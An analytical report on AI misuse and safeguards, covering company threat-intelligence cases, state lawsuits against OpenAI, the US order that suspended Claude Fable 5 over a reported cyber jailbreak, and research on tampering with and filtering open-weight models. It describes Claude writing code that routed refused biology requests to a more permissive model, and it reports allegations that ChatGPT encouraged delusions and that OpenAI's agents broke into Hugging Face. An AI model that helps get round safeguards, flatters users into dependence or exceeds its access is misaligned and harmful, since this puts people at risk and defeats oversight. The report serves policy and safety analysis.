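Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who also reviewed the findings, described the cases as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Klein's more cautious description fits the published evidence better, because readers cannot check Weber's without knowing which institutions were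 involved.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues against both dismissing the findings and overreacting to them. It calls Anthropic's detection and disruption of the attempts encouraging. That is fair for the second case, where the research plan was at a very early stage, but less convincing for the first, because the operator soon returned and the virus research continued.

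### Weapons software, break-ins and propaganda

The same report also covers conventional weapons projects, some of which progressed further. A group in northern Yemen used Claude instead of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

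In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team in Russia that was developing software for attack drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. An investigator who looked at only one of those eight would have had no reason to suspect a weapons project.

Before Anthropic stopped them, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology company. In another attack, they used a single stolen access token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that started the next morning would have been too late for that victim, but it could still have protected others.

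One of the attackers also used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activity may at first look to the company like strange behaviour by a customer in good standing. Cutting off the stolen key stops the thief but may also interrupt the owner's work.

OpenAI's recent reports describe less successful operations. One of them, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts. The first group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the group's operators worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy.

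ChatGPT wrote many of the posts but refused to insult a Chinese dissident. When users in the second group asked for ideas on a system to monitor online opinion, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it for surveillance. OpenAI banned both groups. Most of the posts it found had drawn little or no visible response.

The posts were public, so OpenAI could follow what happened to them after they left ChatGPT. Companies can rarely do this with a laboratory plan or malware. OpenAI also had a stake in the subject, since the first campaign attacked the data centres it depends on, and accounts connected to the second campaign spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. This may help explain why OpenAI devoted a report to campaigns that hardly anyone noticed, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

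OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud in which a fake dating agency in Cambodia targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some messages with ChatGPT and also used an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the network's accounts.

### From a warning sign to a ban

Some investigations start with leads from sources other than the company's own filters. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information as sources of leads. OpenAI began investigating a different Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). WhatsApp could presumably see signs of the fraud that were not obvious from the scammers' requests to ChatGPT.

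A company that is still unsure about an account can take milder steps than a ban. It can watch the account more closely, as OpenAI does when it gives its monitors more context about high-risk users. It can also make the model refuse more of that user's requests, which OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to do. If the user is in a trusted-access programme, the company can withdraw the extra permissions.

Each step does more harm than the last if the company is wrong, and a mistaken ban may shut down a small business that built its product on the model. Since most filter flags are false alarms, it makes sense to start with the milder steps when evidence is thin. But if someone is using the model to break into a hospital, waiting for more evidence could do far more harm than a mistaken ban.

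Anthropic tries to find and ban every account connected to an operation. It then uses what it learns to improve its filters, and sometimes adds monitoring to catch the same people if they return. It may also warn other AI companies and the authorities.

In the chikungunya case, the ban caused a determined operator some inconvenience but did not end the operation. Within weeks, the operator was developing the service again through subscriptions under new identities. When Claude would refuse a biology request, the service now sent it to a more permissive model from another company. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce overrefusal.

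### Why the counts can mislead

Companies choose which misuse cases to publish. Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so its published cases can't show how common misuse is.

Even a complete list of bans would not settle that question. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model each year. In the first year, the company catches 10% of them and bans 100 people. In the second year, it has better tools and catches 30%, so bans triple to 300 although misuse has not changed.

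Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But malware is probably easier to recognise than other parts of an attack, such as gathering information about a target's staff, so people who used Claude only for those parts may be underrepresented among the banned accounts.

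Anthropic came closer to providing a denominator in a recent search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This is more informative than a list of the worst cases because it includes harmless ones. It would be more useful if Anthropic had said how many of the efforts had notable dual-use potential.

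Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse described in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be part of the reason. But Fable 5 only came out in June 2026, and the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. Four of the five biology cases had already come to light in May, before the people involved could have used a public Fable model, so their absence from Fable's records is not evidence of how well its filters work.

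Companies also lose sight of users who switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different AI models for different parts of an operation. One of the weapons developers that Anthropic banned was running a model on an internal network alongside Claude. A company can't easily tell whether a person it refused has given up or got the answer elsewhere. The chikungunya service was switching models, which Anthropic learned only because the service's operator had used Claude to write the code.

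### What eight US states accuse OpenAI of

Threat reports cover people who set out to misuse a model, while the recent lawsuits against OpenAI are largely about users whom ChatGPT allegedly harmed. The steps that work against a scammer make little sense for these users; banning a suicidal teenager, for example, would not make the teenager safe.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not.

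The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable and humanlike so that people would depend on it, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Some complaints cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

These are allegations, and a complaint presents only one side. Even with a genuine transcript, a court might still need to determine what OpenAI knew at the time, whether its public statements were misleading, and whether ChatGPT's answer contributed to what the user did next. The last question is particularly hard in a suicide case, because the person may have been in danger long before using ChatGPT. The states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, since their main claim is about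 deception.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said that no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The reply describes current safeguards but doesn't address the accusation that earlier statements about safety were false.

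According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the incidents in the suits may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Even if the new version is much safer, OpenAI could still be liable for what it said about the old one.

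The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

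The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often ChatGPT harms people, and bans are a similarly poor measure of how many people misuse it. But lawsuits can produce evidence that voluntary reports leave out. If the cases proceed, OpenAI may have to hand over internal warnings, test results and records of how often conversations about suicide went wrong. The states could then compare what the company knew with what it told parents.

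## A case report: the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Companies usually decide for themselves whether a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, but in June 2026 the US government forced that decision on Anthropic. Three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department restricted it over a reported way around its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic shut it off for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything the report described, while officials say the company refused to deal with a real danger.

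### From release to return

On 2 June, a week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order requires federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for new models, according to S&P Global (2026). Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would also get it early.

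Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a White House call about another subject. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

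At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic kept them running and argued that the bypass was minor. Shortly after 5 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing *export controls*, which require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad.

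US rules can also treat giving a foreigner inside the country access to a technology as an export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. It had no quick way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The version with fewer safeguards came back while the public one, Fable 5, stayed offline. That makes sense if the government cared mostly about who the users were, since it could check a list of organisations but not everyone who might sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

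### Why the government acted

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

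David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks also argued that a bypass was not minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

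Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked that access. The company was also suing the Pentagon after a dispute over military use of its models, though a White House official said this had nothing to do with the order.

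People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything, and say the first call came with a deadline but no explanation. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch. A source close to the company had earlier made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had notified the government several times without objection. When a scheme is voluntary and involves no formal decision, a company can easily interpret the government's silence as approval.

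Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask a large cloud provider about security risks and that Amazon keeps those discussions private. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, were a concern. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level.

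At least five other companies also called officials about the models. Fox Business reports that these companies and Amazon had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. Anthropic believed the government had received only one narrow potential jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence that would settle which account is right.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre for AI. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

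Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards on a very capable model may still leave a gap that worries a government. But the public knows CAISI's judgement only from Anthropic, which benefits from it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* offers some independent support, since its testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. They tested the model in July, however, presumably after Anthropic had strengthened it.

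### Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

Anthropic tested less capable models on the same flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company concluded that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

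Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as ordinary defensive work that a company could not block without making the model worse for defenders. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris says they had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders value the models than of how serious the bypass was.

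Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these answers gave attackers no uplift, but it doesn't show whether the same bypass would have worked on harder problems. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the test can't show whether Fable 5 has abilities they lack. Someone would have to try the bypass on flaws that the weaker models miss, and Anthropic's post describes no such experiment.

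The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. Under the four categories of cyber work the company published in early July, Fable 5's filters should block exploit writing even for known flaws. If the code counts as an exploit, the filters failed at one of their main functions, even though the code gave nobody anything new. Anthropic calls the incident a borderline case involving only routine defence.

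### What the fix cost programmers

Working with the government, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often.

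Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the drop in performance on Mercor's own benchmarks. Fable 5's success rate on software engineering tasks fell by about 10 percentage points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from diagnosing faults in running systems, where the rate dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. The success rate on professional tasks outside programming barely changed. Mercor compared the whole product before and after, so it did not isolate the classifier's effect, but the pattern is what one would expect from a filter that sends debugging requests to a weaker model.

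If Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, the new classifier made Fable 5 worse at debugging without making the public noticeably safer. The classifier may still have been worth adding to get the model back online. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* welcomes the return but objects that defenders must now work more slowly than attackers.

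### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is modeled on the software industry's scoring system for security flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

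| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No further | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single flaw | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
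| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum gives a level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 whatever its other scores would be. Assessors may raise the final level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

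Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, which gets the highest rating of 4, and a database attack that any tutorial explains, which gets the lowest rating of 0.

Adding the scores can understate the danger of a jailbreak that few people could find. One that a foreign intelligence service developed over months and kept secret would score low on discoverability, even though the service might be the most dangerous possible user. Assessors can raise a level, but that helps only if they know who has the jailbreak.

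If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would score 0. The government would presumably have disputed the capability score, but the scale would have narrowed the argument to a question both sides could test. It also matters who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of what they find and decide alone how quickly to respond.

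### When the comparison keeps moving

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools attackers have at the time, so a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell flaw would have scored high in December 2021 but scores 0 today.

This directs effort to the jailbreaks that matter. A security team that treated every forbidden answer as an emergency would spend its time on information anyone can look up, and each new filter would interfere with more programmers' work.

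But Log4Shell is an easy case, because defenders could look for the flaw and fix it once it was public. If a rival's model became able to find a flaw nobody had reported, Fable 5 would add little to what an attacker could already do. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would then score lower, even though every computer with the flaw would be as exposed as before.

The scores also depend on the least careful developer. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak gets a lower severity score at every other company. The whole industry could become more dangerous while each developer truthfully reported low scores. Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability thresholds guard against this by using fixed baseline years, but the severity scale has no fixed baseline.

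I think a moving comparison is suitable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but not for deciding how much protection a model needs. A company could also record a second score, measured against the tools available on a fixed date. If the current score fell while the fixed one stayed high, readers would know that other tools had caught up and that the danger remained.

### Government influence after the order

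The case shows that the US government can get a leading model withdrawn within a day, at least if the company chooses to comply. It is unclear whether the suspension prevented any attacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online.

It is unclear whether the order was lawful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but now that the government has lifted the controls, a court may never decide the question.

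Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Instead, it reached a private settlement. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The June executive order had made cooperation voluntary, but the department can now reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

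OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.6, showing the model to the government before release and, at the government's request, offering it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that this limited release came on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step, and by mid-July GPT-5.6 Sol was competing with Fable 5 for subscribers, according to Willison's (2026) *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*.

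Such a preview is much less disruptive than a recall because no customer has yet built anything on the model. It also gives officials time to examine the safeguards before outsiders can attack them. But OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best models were offline by government order, so it is hard to know how free the company felt to refuse. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

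## Experiments on open-weight models: which safeguards survive release

The US government could force Claude Fable 5 offline within a day because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled. An order against an open-weight model would not affect copies people had already downloaded, which they can run without filters or any risk of a ban. In experiments, removing dangerous material from the training data has held up best as a safeguard, but a model trained this way can still use such material if someone puts it in the prompt.

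Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training at modest cost. In *TamperBench* (2026), researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, and found the defences largely unsuccessful. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), the team could defeat the built-in safeguards of every model tested.

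Some open models need little tampering before they can be misused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also be able to use an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. The closed model's provider would not see this preparation.

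### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one of them to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually tested how often an open model refused harmful requests. Those tests cover only the published version, which a determined attacker would change.

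The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, which cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with web access, and another for hacking.

The researchers compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see what the release would add to what people could already download. They also compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusal training.

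| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Lower | Too close to separate |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The model improved a lot in biology, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could search the web. It was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four other tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

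The hacking version barely improved. None of the models could complete any of five attacks on simulated networks without hints. The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with security knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded the retrained model had not reached High in either field. That conclusion helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. METR (2025), an outside reviewer, assessed the test method but not whether OpenAI should release the model.

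The test rightly measured what an attacker could make of the model. Its result is only a lower limit on that, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and did not try adding back the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their retrained model with rivals that had not been retrained, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

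Like the jailbreak severity scale, a comparison with existing open models has the weakness that its baseline keeps changing. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

This result is out of date. Even in 2025, o3 was not OpenAI's most capable system in biology, since the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High. OpenAI now treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Open models have also improved. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model in December and reports that it beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the company's private test tasks. Gpt-oss managed its time and tools poorly when hacking, and an attacker who repeated OpenAI's experiment today would start with a model that manages them much better.

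The developers of these newer models would therefore need to rerun the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the worst case for an open model requires studying the model after malicious training, and that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also treats testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

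### Removing knowledge before the model learns it

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas filtering the training data keeps it out, so an attacker has to put it there.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and the others on filtered versions of it.

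The filter works in two stages. Software first searches every document for terms from a long list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain so few of these terms that they stay in the training data without further checks. A classifier then identifies which of the rest are about dangerous biology, so that an ordinary article on hospital hygiene can stay in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

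For the main phase of training, the researchers chose to be stricter and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only in the last, shorter phase of one model's training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%.

To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related but fairly harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second test, which required judging each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

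### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the science they had missed, in 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Such suppression usually fails within several hundred steps.

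The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and someone who can run that can usually run more. The researchers argue that an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The harmless question set and the papers behind it cost more than $200,000 to put together, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need scarcer expertise. This argument is plausible, but they could not test it, and a capable model might help to write such a collection.

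Filtering also survived further training on harmless text. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models learned nothing new about dangerous biology. The alternative method, *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a forbidden subject, quickly stopped working. If this were a model's only safeguard, a clinic could accidentally remove it by training the model on its own letters.

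Filtering did not prevent misuse when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods cover different weaknesses, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

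How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. Someone who has already found the right paper can read it, so a model that only repeats the answer gives little uplift. A more capable model could compare twenty papers, identify which method suits the user's equipment and explain it to a beginner. O'Brien, who led the project, has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open models and that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

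The same property could be an advantage for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use knowledge out of a model and then let vetted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers removed toxic and abusive text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the harm requires specific knowledge. Handling a particular virus requires precise facts that appear in few documents, while writing an insulting message takes no special knowledge that a filter could remove. If they are right, filtering can do little about harassment or fraud.

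### A modest result at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models on the rest. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

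The unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose, so the experiment is better evidence that filtering is harmless than that it is effective. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

They also found that a filter can do well on test examples and still fail to reduce a model's weapons knowledge. Of the six classifiers they tried, a large Claude model following written rules was the best at sorting artificial examples. But when they used it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples.

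Outsiders know little about how much companies filter the training data for their products. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about it. But OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for gpt-oss.

### Filtering words instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a filter that can hide part of a training document from a model. If a gardening article contained one sentence about a waterborne disease, this filter could hide only that sentence, whereas a document filter would have to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford tested the filter on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to measure, so they tried to remove medical knowledge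 while keeping knowledge of biology.

Filtering the training data word by word left the largest model tested no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead left it no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

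The 7,000-fold figure compares two ways of training a model from the beginning. An attacker who starts with a finished model needs far less than 7,000 times the effort. In a separate measurement, a model filtered word by word needed 13 times as much further training to recover the removed knowledge as one that had gone through *unlearning*, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much.

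The word filter unexpectedly made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions, perhaps because the filtered model could tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. This suggests that a model does not have to know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. However, the filtered model was worse than an unfiltered one at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily have it refuse one branch and discuss the other.

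### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers could also try to make a finished model hard to retrain. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why such defences erode under continued training, describes two ways they could succeed. Either the model keeps refusing no matter what the attacker does, or it becomes useless when the attacker makes it comply.

So far neither has worked for long. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, the best unlearning methods resist several hundred training steps. This is probably because they suppress knowledge instead of removing it, so a little training restores it.

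Newer work therefore builds in resistance during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, take one that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measure how much medical text an attacker needs before the model predicts medical articles as well as one trained on all the data.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filter alone | Word-by-word filter | Document filter, then unlearning | Document filter with DETER |
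|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, the new method made the attack take about 20 times as long. The model lost little general ability, but it got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

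Fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, was enough to undo document filtering alone, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on 300 million. The first study measured how well a model predicts the text of medical articles, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well it answers questions. A model can probably learn the style and vocabulary of medical articles quickly without learning enough facts to answer questions about them. I would put more weight on the *Deep Ignorance* result because answering questions is closer to what an attacker wants, but the contrast shows how much a claim of "tamper resistance" depends on the test.

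When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the advantage over word-by-word filtering disappeared on medical questions, though the model still had less medical knowledge than one with only a document filter. Even 2 million tokens is a small amount of text for anyone who can train a model.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that avoids training two models. The developer adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, only the virology group learns from it, and the developer can later delete that group. In tests with the company AE Studio, deletion was about as effective as filtering at removing knowledge, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore.

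With this method, a developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted biologists and publish a version without the virology group. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

### Whether filtering can work for cyberattacks

Cybersecurity was one of four subjects in Anthropic's tests, and deleting the group of neurons for cybersecurity worked, as it did for the other subjects. But the tests measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could break into computer systems. A model might predict security reports badly and still be good at finding mistakes in code.

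This is likely because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to understand what a program does and where it could go wrong, and a programmer needs the same understanding to fix the flaw. A developer could remove collections of attack code and manuals for breaking into systems, but few people would want a model if everything that taught it to understand software were removed too.

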